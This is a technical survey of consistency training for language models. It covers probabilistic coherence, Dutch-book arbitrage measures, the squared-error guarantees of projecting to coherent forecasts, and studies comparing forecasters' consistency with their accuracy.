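# Training language models with logical and probabilistic consistency rewards

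## What it means to train on consistency instead of correct answers

Consistency training adjusts a language model so that its answers agree with one another. A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next in a text, and it answers a question by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers usually train such a model toward answers that people or programs have marked as correct. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) defines consistency training as any procedure that pushes a model toward similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples without needing such marked answers. Many methods also train for other relations, such as opposite answers to opposite questions. It is an open question whether a model trained to satisfy some relations between its answers also comes to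 satisfy others, and whether it is right more often.

A pair of geography questions shows what there is to train on. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, and the model answered No 198 times. They also asked whether the Salar de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River, and it answered No 126 times out of 200. In a typical answer to the first question the model compared hemispheres, since the river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina. In a typical answer to the second it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who has never heard of either place can tell that something is wrong, because one of two places at different latitudes must lie south of the other. Finding out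 which answer is false takes a map. (It is the second.)

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and tested 15 models on them, all since superseded. They counted a pair only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two forms and the errors followed a general lean toward Yes or No on that type of question. The resulting rates, which exclude milder contradictions, ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

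*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) defines a consistency check as a set of related questions with a rule that if the questions stand in relation P, the true answers, whatever they are, must stand in relation Q. In the paper's example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not identify which. Answers that satisfy Q may still all be false.

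### Why anyone would train this way

Sometimes the correct answer won't be known for years. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked for the probabilities of one-day stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and could score the consistency of the forecasts immediately. Some outcomes can never be observed. For example, if a court jails a suspect, nobody learns whether he would have offended again. In other cases the correct answer is available but expensive, because an expert has to write or check every answer.

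People also cannot judge every answer. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. No person can give the correct evaluation of a difficult position, but any beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns or castling rights leaves the game unchanged. In rare cases, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's estimated winning chances by as much as 69%.

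Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give another reason to train on consistency that applies even where labels are plentiful. Some faults appear only when several answers are compared. For example, a model may adapt its answer to the opinion a user has just expressed, and each reply can look sensible on its own. Training that scores one reply at a time does not score the differences between replies.

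### Logical consistency, coherence and sample agreement

A model is *consistent* when its answers to related questions relate to each other as the questions require. Three kinds of consistency matter here, and a model can have one without the others.

Logical consistency concerns a model's plain assertions. They are inconsistent if they include both a statement and its negation, or if they include a premise and a rule but also the negation of what follows from them.

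A model's stated probabilities are *coherent* when a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Bruno de Finetti proved an equivalent condition in terms of bets. For a claim A and its negation, coherence requires P(A) + P(not A) = 1. This is stricter than requiring consistent yes-or-no answers. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.3 would answer Yes to the first and No to the second, which is consistent, but its probabilities sum to 1.2. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested coherence on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in a simulation where artificial agents revise their probabilities after seeing those of their neighbours. Over 2,304 agent states, the paired probabilities summed to 1.18 on average. Larger models do better but not perfectly; Andrews and Sarkar found some incoherence in all fifteen models they examined,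 including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

*Sample agreement* is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Its answers can differ because language models generate them partly at random. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which an answer's empirical probability is the number of times it appears in N samples, divided by N. Existing methods then reward the model for low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are and is zero when all N are the same. On the geography questions, Gemini's sample agreement was 99% for one form and 63% for the other, yet its answers to the two forms contradicted each other.

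The literature blurs these distinctions by using "self-consistency" in two senses. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), it means choosing an answer by its frequency among samples, in the simplest case by majority vote. Pres and colleagues use it for every relation between answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) confuses the two senses when it cites Pres and colleagues as an example of rewarding agreement among samples, although their proposal covers negation, entailment and many other relations.

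### The objective

Pres and colleagues start from the two objectives that dominate current practice, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which treat each question separately. Supervised fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, each of which pairs a question x with a desired answer y. The developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the sum of log p(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to each desired answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the average score.

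Their addition is a function φ that takes a whole set of related questions and the model's answers to them, and returns a higher number the better the answers fit together. In the simplest version φ is 0 when the required relation holds and −1 when it fails. Training then maximizes

L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

where L is the ordinary objective, E is the average over the answers that the model would draw, and λ sets the weight of consistency against everything else. For a paraphrase φ checks that the answers match; for a reversed question it checks that they are opposite. A short program can compute φ in such cases. For looser relations, such as whether two essays make compatible claims, Pres and colleagues suggest a second language model as judge, which brings that judge's errors into the training signal.

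If we assume that every answer other than No in the geography example was a Yes, and pair the answers to the two forms at random, about 37% of pairs are opposite, so the expected φ is −0.63. A perfectly consistent model would reach 0.

The term L preserves old skills, but Pres and colleagues also include it to rule out trivial solutions, in which the answers are consistent but useless. It can reward known correct answers or penalize the model for drifting from its original version. A second term that rules out trivial solutions is called an *anchor*.

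### Three ways to optimize it

The most direct method is to train with a differentiable loss, which is a penalty smooth enough for calculus to show how to change the model's parameters to reduce it. Dragonevskiy's penalty for a claim and its negation is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1| / 2, multiplied by λ and added to an ordinary task loss. If the two probabilities sum to 1.18, the penalty is 0.09. Lowering either probability by the same amount reduces the penalty equally, so the formula does not favour correcting the one that is wrong. The probabilities must also depend smoothly on the parameters. Dragonevskiy uses the model's internal probability of beginning its reply with an affirmative word. A probability that the model writes out in its reply, as in Imel and Qi's simulation, would not work because it is sampled text, and the sampling step is not differentiable.

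Reinforcement learning avoids that obstacle by using φ as a reward. In the policy-gradient version, the training program samples several answers, scores them, and changes the parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. It uses only the score of each answer, so φ can be any program or judge, but the training signal is noisier and the method requires a great deal of sampling. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains a model this way to pick the better of two candidate responses, which it sees in both orders. Each verdict receives +1 or −1 for correctness, with small adjustments for length and format. The method then adds λ times a consistency reward, which is +1 if the model chose the same response in both orders and −1 if it did not. The correctness reward ties training to the right answers,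 and it requires labels.

The remaining method is self-training. The developer samples sets of answers to related questions, discards the sets that fail φ, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The remaining answers are *pseudo-labels*, meaning that the model produced them but training treats them as correct. Pres and colleagues derive this procedure from the more general idea of posterior regularization, which finds the consistent distribution nearest to the model's current one and moves the model toward it. They note that most earlier work does this for a single round. They also discuss hard constraints, which generally have to be applied while the model is answering, by discarding inconsistent replies, and don't change its parameters.

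In self-training on the geography questions, under the same assumptions as before, about 37 of every 100 sampled pairs would pass the logical filter, and 98% of those would answer No to the first form and Yes to the second. Fine-tuning on them would move the model's answers to the reversed question from 37% Yes toward 98% Yes, and Yes is correct. A reward for sample agreement would tend to reinforce the contradiction instead, because the majority answer to each form is No. But the logical filter leads to the correct answer here only because the answer the model gave more consistently happened to be correct. If the model had given a wrong answer to one question 99% of the time, the same filter would have trained it to answer the other question wrongly too.

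### Perfect consistency without knowledge

The usual measure of how far a forecast is from the truth is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. As an example, three forecasters each give a probability for a true claim A and for its negation.

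| Forecaster | P(A) | P(not A) | Sum | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.5 to everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Always certain of the same false story | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Well informed, slightly incoherent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.025 |

The negation check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1. A forecaster that always answers 0.5, which is Imel and Qi's example, passes perfectly but provides no information. A forecaster that is certain and always wrong also passes, despite having the worst possible score, while an informative forecaster can fail. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are coherent on any set of events, so adding more checks would not expose the error. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore proposes coherence penalties as a supplement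 to other training signals and rejects them as a standalone objective, because the beliefs behind coherent answers could be arbitrary.

Sample agreement has the same gap, since a model that answers No to every question agrees with itself completely. Pres and colleagues also mention models so cautious that they never say anything that could be contradicted. A model has *collapsed* when its consistency score is high but its answers have become uninformative or wrong. Some of Dragonevskiy's training runs without an anchor collapsed, either to probabilities that were all 0.5 or to confident, mutually consistent answers unrelated to the truth.

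### What a study can measure

Training should at least reduce the quantity it penalizes. This reduction is the result on the *trained check*, and it shows that the optimization worked.

A *held-out check* tests a model on content, wording or a rule that training did not use, and what success shows depends on which of these is new. New content means applying the same rule and phrasing to other facts, such as testing negation pairs about rivers after training on pairs about capitals. Success there rules out memorized answers. New wording keeps the rule but changes the phrasing. Dragonevskiy trained with a Russian phrase equivalent to "it is not the case that" and tested with one equivalent to "it is false that", to see whether the effect depended on a particular string of words. A new rule is the hardest test, such as training on negation and testing whether "A is larger than B" and "B is larger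 than C" lead to "A is larger than C". Pres and colleagues hope for this last kind of transfer and compare it to instruction tuning, where models trained on some formats of instruction learned to follow instructions in general, but this is a conjecture that their paper does not test.

*Accuracy* is the share of correct answers or, for probabilities, the Brier score. Measuring it requires the labels that consistency training was meant to do without, so researchers test it on questions with known answers and have to assume that the result carries over to questions with unknown answers. Many training runs also combine a consistency term with an anchor built from correct answers, and the anchor alone can raise accuracy. To credit the gain to consistency, researchers have to train a second model on only the anchor and show that the combined training does better.

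## What probability theory guarantees about coherence and accuracy

Coherence alone does not guarantee accuracy, but an incoherent forecaster does worse than necessary whatever turns out to be true. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti described this harm in two ways, as money lost on bets and as squared error that the forecaster could have avoided. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that both descriptions lead to the same definition of coherence. Dragonevskiy relies on the second when he argues that penalizing incoherence need not make a model less accurate.

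### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7. De Finetti treats this as the model's price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. A bettor may either buy the ticket from the model or sell it to the model for 0.70. A *Dutch book* is a combination of such trades on which the bettor makes money whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book against it exists.

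If all the probabilities come from a single distribution, every ticket costs exactly its expected value under that distribution. Any combination of trades then has an expected profit of zero, so it cannot make money in every case. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, prove the converse using Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities. If no distribution reproduces the stated probabilities, then by the lemma, there is a combination of tickets that can never cost its holder anything afterwards but has a negative price, so the model pays the bettor to take it.

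Andrews and Sarkar turn the theorem into a measurement. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the events in question and p₁, …, pₙ the model's stated probabilities. The events divide the possible outcomes into *atoms* ω₁, …, ωₘ, which are the finest cases that the events can tell apart. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event Eᵢ occurs in case ωⱼ, and 0 if it does not. The bettor's stake on event Eᵢ is bᵢ, the number of tickets bought, with a negative number for tickets sold. The *arbitrage profit* is then

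ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The sum Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) is the bettor's gain in case ωⱼ, after paying for the tickets. The inner minimum is the gain in the worst case, and the bettor chooses stakes to maximize it. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. The expression is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves exactly. Its value is zero when the probabilities are coherent and positive otherwise.

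Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with an unusually incoherent set of stock forecasts. They define z as the next day's return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's last 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges do not overlap and together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, but they sum to 0.7833.

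The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If z lands between −1 and 1, one of the narrow-range tickets pays the bettor a third, which covers the third the bettor owes on the wide-range ticket. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.0111 per unit staked.

Andrews and Sarkar use a duality argument to show that the arbitrage profit equals the smallest distance d such that changing each probability by at most d makes the set coherent. In the stock example, raising the two narrow ranges by 0.0111 each and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 closes the gap of 0.0334. For a claim and its negation, the distance is half the amount by which the sum of their probabilities differs from 1. Dragonevskiy uses this distance as the penalty for negation.

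The profit depends on the choice of questions. Any two of the three stock probabilities are coherent by themselves, and the contradiction appears only when the bettor can trade on all three. Adding events to a set can raise the profit but never lower it.

### The nearest coherent forecast

The sure-loss result has little relevance to a model that never bets, but the result about squared error applies to anyone who uses a forecast. It can be shown geometrically. If a model assigns P(A) = 0.7 and P(not A) = 0.5 to a claim A, its forecast is the point (0.7, 0.5). The perfect forecast is (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false, and the coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between these two. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, credit de Finetti with the general version, in which the coherent forecasts are all the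 weighted averages of the possible perfect forecasts. For three events such as "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", Hess and Levine draw the coherent set as a tetrahedron. Each face corresponds to an inequality and to a bet that makes a sure profit against any forecast that violates it.

Let f be an incoherent forecast, g the coherent forecast nearest to it, and v the perfect forecast for whatever turns out to be true. Predd and colleagues prove an inequality that for squared error reads

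|v − g|² ≤ |v − f|² − |f − g|²

The left side is the total squared error after moving from f to g, the nearest coherent point. Whichever v is true, this error is lower than the original by at least the squared distance moved. This follows from the angle at g between the directions to f and v. If the angle were less than 90 degrees, some point on the segment from g to v would be closer to f than g is. That point would also be coherent, because the coherent set contains the segment between any two of its members. But g is the nearest coherent point, so the angle must be at least 90 degrees. At exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives equality, and a wider angle makes the reduction in error larger.

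The coherent point nearest to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The table gives the summed squared error of both probabilities for this move and for a move to (0.5, 0.5).

| P(A), P(not A) | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 (incoherent) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 (nearest coherent) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (also coherent) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

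The gain in accuracy can be much larger than the minimum. Predd and colleagues consider a forecast of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for a second event that must occur if the first does. This is like giving Argentina a higher chance of winning the World Cup than of surviving the group stage. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both events. Switching to it lowers the summed squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if Argentina survives the group stage but does not win.

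Predd and colleagues also prove a result for every *proper scoring rule*, meaning a continuous penalty that forecasters expect to minimize only by stating the probability they actually believe. Squared error is proper; for example, someone who believes an event has a 0.6 chance expects a squared error of 0.24 from saying 0.6 and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 from saying 0.6 but only 0.47 from saying 0.65. Under any proper rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible case. No such alternative exists for a coherent forecast, so only information about the world can identify a better one.

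The nearest coherent point depends on the scoring rule, so a change guaranteed to improve the score under one proper rule can worsen it under another. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 in one phrasing and 0.99 in another. For squared error, the nearest coherent forecast is the average, 0.745. For the logarithmic score, another common rule, which is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, Hess and Levine's formula takes the geometric mean of the odds and gives 0.909. Moving both answers to 0.909 lowers the total logarithmic score by 0.51 whether the claim is true or false. But if the claim is false, the same move raises the summed squared error from 1.23 to 1.65.

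### Can a coherence penalty lower accuracy?

The table shows that a model can become coherent and less accurate at the same time, which complicates Dragonevskiy's conclusion from the projection result that an arbitrage penalty "does not trade off against proper-score accuracy at the optimum". A model that moves from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.5 becomes perfectly coherent, but if A is true its error rises from 0.34 to 0.50. Among coherent pairs, only those with P(A) between about 0.588 and 0.608 lower the error both when A is true and when it is false. The penalty does not favour these pairs over any others that sum to 1.

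Gradient training may not end in that narrow interval. If training adjusted the two probabilities directly, the penalty |P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / 2 would lower both at the same rate, to 0.6 and 0.4. But a neural network computes its probabilities from other quantities. In the simplest case, each probability has its own adjustable log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which training changes in very small steps. The probability closer to 0.5 responds more strongly, so P(not A) falls faster than P(A), and the pair ends at about 0.609 and 0.391. If A is false, the error rises from 0.740 to 0.741, a tiny increase, but enough to break the guarantee. In a language model, the same parameters also produce the answers to every other question, so training can move the probabilities much further from the nearest coherent point.

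*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) shows that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move part of the way to the nearest coherent forecast. Moving from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.65 and 0.45 lowers the summed error to 0.325 if A is true and to 0.725 if it is false. But a forecast of 0.45 and 0.6 is also less incoherent than the original, and if A is true its error is 0.66, nearly double the original error.

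Dragonevskiy's claim is easier to defend because it applies only "at the optimum". If training includes an anchor based on known outcomes and the model can represent any set of probabilities, the most accurate forecast is the true distribution. That distribution is coherent, so the anchor and the penalty favour the same answer. Dragonevskiy says that his proposition assumes such an anchor, and that the runs that collapsed without one therefore do not refute it. The assumption that the model can represent any set of probabilities is harder to accept, since a real model has limited capacity and the best forecasts it can produce may not be coherent.

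*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that people with limited time and memory often have to choose between accuracy and coherence. To judge which of two cities is larger, people commonly go through clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that distinguishes the two. This method never produces circular judgments. A more careful version keeps a tally and stops only when one city leads by two clues. The paper argues that this version is likely to be more accurate, though it does not fully test the claim, and gives a case where the version produces a circle, ranking city A above B, B above C, and C above A. This is compatible with Predd and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that a better coherent forecast exists for every incoherent one, but not that the forecaster has the means to find it.

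Even moving to the nearest coherent point guarantees an improvement only in the total squared error. If A is true, changing P(A) from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the squared error on that question from 0.09 to 0.16, and the total falls only because the error on the negated question falls by more. If A is false, the error on the negated question rises instead. A user who asks only one of the two questions is therefore not guaranteed a more accurate answer.

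The guaranteed gain is also small when the incoherence is small, because it grows with the square of the distance to the nearest coherent point. In the stock example that squared distance is 0.00037, which is the total improvement guaranteed over three forecasts. If an experiment removes slight incoherence and finds a large gain in accuracy, most of that gain needs another explanation.

Dragonevskiy applied the projection directly to a base model's answers, without changing the model's parameters. He used 206 groups of related real-world claims, 412 claims in all. On negation pairs, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2%. On pairs that put one claim in two phrasings, it fell from 50.0% to 46.8%, a difference of at most about a dozen claims. Presumably he counted an answer as accurate if it was on the correct side of 0.5. If so, the fall does not conflict with the theorem, because the theorem's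 guarantee is about squared error and does not extend to the share of correct yes-or-no answers. For example, if a true claim receives 0.55 in one phrasing and 0.35 in the other, one answer is on the correct side. Averaging moves both answers to 0.45, which is on the wrong side, but reduces their summed squared error from 0.625 to 0.605.

### Andrews's case for using all the axioms

Andrews bases his proposal for coherence penalties on the "if and only if" in de Finetti's theorem. He calls it a *representation theorem*, a result stating that behaviour obeys certain axioms exactly when some well-defined objective or belief could account for it. Most tests of language models check a few selected identities, and a model can pass those while remaining incoherent. Suppose the stock model had also given probabilities of 0.6000, 0.6167 and 0.1833 to the complements of its three events. The probabilities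 of each event and its complement would sum to exactly 1, so the model would pass a negation test, but the bettor would still have the same sure profit.

The linear program leaves no such gaps, because if the profit is zero, some probability distribution fits all the answers, and no further test of the same answers could find a violation of the probability axioms. New questions might still reveal one, so Andrews suggests generating large numbers of synthetic problems, possibly with a second model that looks for weak spots. He would describe each problem in several wordings and count disagreements between the wordings as violations. He would also give the model a fixed role within each batch, such as weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

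Once the program has extracted everything that coherence implies for a set of answers, neither the penalty nor any other method that checks only whether the answers are coherent can detect the remaining errors. Andrews therefore proposes the penalties only as a supplement.

Andrews extends the scheme from beliefs to choices. Sydney Afriat's theorem covers a shopper who faces different prices and budgets. The shopper's choices could come from maximizing some utility function, which ranks baskets by how much the shopper values them, unless the choices contradict one another in a specific way. For example, the shopper might buy basket X when Y was affordable, and later buy Y when X cost less. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's theorem covers investments with uncertain payoffs, where a single probability distribution and a single utility function must together explain every choice. Andrews uses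 both theorems to derive penalties that need no correct answers, but he reports no training experiments with them.

### How authors who disagree make a model incoherent

Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training can produce incoherence even when it works perfectly. His preprint has had no outside peer review, but the argument is simple enough to check by hand. Language models first learn by minimizing negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. In a simple example, two authors each wrote half of a collection of texts. One always asserts a claim A, and the other always denies it. Each author uses their own favourite style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the other's with probability (1 − ρ)/2, so ρ measures how well style identifies the author.

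With ρ = 0.6, the author who asserts A writes formally 80% of the time, and the author who denies it writes formally 20% of the time. A model that has learned these texts perfectly gives A a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in a casual one. Its probabilities for A and not A sum to 1 within each style, but a bettor can buy a ticket on A at the casual price of 0.2, sell one at the formal price of 0.8, and keep 0.6 whether or not A is true. Dragonevskiy gives this profit as ρ. It takes two one-unit bets, so the profit per unit staked is ρ/2, or 0.3. Training on more text of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency, because the model already matches the texts exactly.

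Dragonevskiy acknowledges the objection that style in these texts is evidence about who is writing, and that a rational forecaster should use evidence. He replies that he requires equal probabilities only across phrasings that the developer has declared equivalent. A user of the finished model can ask formally or casually, and the choice carries no information about whether A is true. The training objective never includes the developer's declaration, so the model continues to treat the style of the question as a clue.

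The reply succeeds if the developer has correctly chosen which phrasings to treat as equivalent. A tax question written in British English may well call for a different answer from the same question in American English, and a penalty that made the two answers match would discard useful information. The argument also concerns an idealized model of an artificial set of texts. Dragonevskiy found differences between question formats in four small models, but he notes that fitting such a pattern to the theorem afterwards does not test the theorem.

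Removing this kind of incoherence lowers the model's total error about the fact but raises the loss that pretraining minimizes. In the example, if the model has to give A the same probability in both styles, the best probability for predicting these texts is 0.5, and its average log-likelihood loss on the claim rises from 0.50 to 0.69. The summed squared error of its two answers, scored against the truth of A, falls from 0.68 to 0.50 whether A is true or false.

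### Why training uses small checks

The linear program is quick to solve when there are few atoms. Andrews and Sarkar's largest problem for a single stock has four return ranges on each of four days, which makes 4⁴ = 256 atoms. But each additional event can double the number of atoms, so twenty logically unrelated yes-or-no claims generate 2²⁰, or more than a million. Andrews correctly describes the program's running time as polynomial in the number of atoms and events, but the number of atoms can itself grow exponentially with the number of events. Dragonevskiy cites earlier proofs that deciding whether a set of probabilities is fully coherent is *NP-complete*. NP-complete problems are among the hardest whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, and no known method solves them all in polynomial time.

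He therefore limits the bettor to groups of at most k related claims. With k = 2, the bettor can trade on a claim and its negation, or on two phrasings of one claim. With k = 3, the groups also include a conjunction with its two parts, or the three comparisons in "A is larger than B, B is larger than C, so A is larger than C". For any fixed k, the number of groups grows only polynomially, and each group needs only a small linear program. The measure is the largest profit available in any single group. It can miss contradictions. With k = 2, it would miss the one in the stock example, because every pair of probabilities is coherent but the three together are not.

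The guarantee about squared error still holds under this simplification. Its proof requires only that the set of permitted forecasts contains every possible perfect forecast and the whole line between any two of its members. Dragonevskiy points out that the set of forecasts that pass all the small checks has both properties. Moving a forecast to the nearest point in this set therefore still lowers the total squared error in every possible case, with the same restrictions as before. The guaranteed gain may be smaller, because the forecast is at least as close to this larger set as to the original one.

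Dragonevskiy also predicts that a model trained on groups of up to k claims will become coherent on new examples of the same patterns, but not on patterns that need k + 1 claims. This prediction does not follow from the mathematics, which shows only that a set of probabilities can pass every check on groups of up to k claims and still fail a check on a larger group. Training on the smaller groups might also improve coherence on larger ones.

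## Whether more consistent models are more accurate

The theorems guarantee that every incoherent forecast has a better coherent alternative, but not that the more coherent of two models is usually more accurate. Researchers can test this without training anything, by measuring consistency and accuracy in many existing models. Two such comparisons found that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, though the relation is strong for some consistency checks and absent for others. Making a model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

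### Building checks from forecasting questions

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models on events that happened after their training data ended. It used 242 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and 1,000 more that a language model wrote from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, so the correct answers were known.

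OpenAI's GPT-4o then turned these base questions into sets of logically related ones. From a question A it wrote "not A", and from two questions it wrote combinations such as "A and B". A random pair can produce an absurd question, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A language model therefore rated how relevant the two questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 best combinations for each check. Another model call rejected sets that lacked the intended logical relation, such as those where the detailed conditions of the "negated" question were not the exact opposite of the original's. The forecasting model received each question separately.

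Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency in two ways. Their *arbitrage violation* is related to arbitrage profit but assumes a different kind of betting. Andrews and Sarkar fix the prices and limit the stakes, whereas here the price moves as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from p to q gains ln q − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. The violation is the largest total gain that the bettor can guarantee. For a claim and its negation it equals

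V = −2 ln( √[P(A) · (1 − P(not A))] + √[(1 − P(A)) · P(not A)] )

If a model gives the two claims 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.01 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues measure the violation by this guaranteed gain and count a check as failed if it is 0.01 or more. The theorem implies that the corrected prices would improve the model's total logarithmic score by at least the same amount.

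The *frequentist violation* starts from an imaginary forecaster that simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurred. Its probabilities would break the rules slightly by chance. The measure divides the observed gap by a quantity proportional to the gap that chance would typically produce, which for negation gives

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(not A)(1 − P(not A)) + 0.001]

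A check fails above 0.129, a limit that a forecaster with 400 simulations would exceed about 1% of the time. Both measures give a gap more weight when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) each have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but the arbitrage violation is 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

### Which checks go with accuracy

The study covered fifteen forecasters, many of them the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. Paleka and colleagues left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. They correlated each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on the base questions. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate. Each cell gives the correlation for the arbitrage violation, then for the frequentist violation.

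| Check | Rule | Metaculus and Manifold | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
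| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| Conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Double conditional | P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
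| All ten together | | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The conditional and double conditional checks are the only ones whose correlations with accuracy are about 0.7 or more in all four columns. The expected-evidence check also involves conditional probabilities, but its correlations range from −0.11 to 0.77, so involving them does not guarantee a high correlation. Negation, the check that training experiments use most readily, correlates with accuracy on only one of the two sets of questions.

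This may be partly because an uninformative forecaster can easily pass most of the checks. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything satisfies seven of the ten, failing only the conditional check (where 0.5 · 0.5 is 0.25 instead of 0.5), the double conditional check and the "but" check. On the news questions, arbitrage violations on these three checks correlate most strongly with the Brier score. On the Metaculus and Manifold questions, the two conditional checks again have the strongest correlations, while the correlation for the "but" check is only 0.20.

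The sample is too small to support fine distinctions. After the exclusions, at most fourteen forecasters remained. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.86 for a correlation of 0.60, and from about 0.76 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.92. But the same models appear more than once, so the forecasters are not independent and the real uncertainty is larger. The strong result for the conditional check is unlikely to be due to chance, but the negative correlations for negation could easily be.

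Even the better models in the study were often inconsistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks on the Metaculus and Manifold questions when scored with the arbitrage measure.

### Fifteen newer models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar made a similar comparison with models from 2025 and 2026. They chose 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked it to estimate probabilities for the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and asked about each event in a separate session.

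More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Ranking the fifteen models by mean arbitrage profit and by Brier score produced similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit but only 32 in Brier score.

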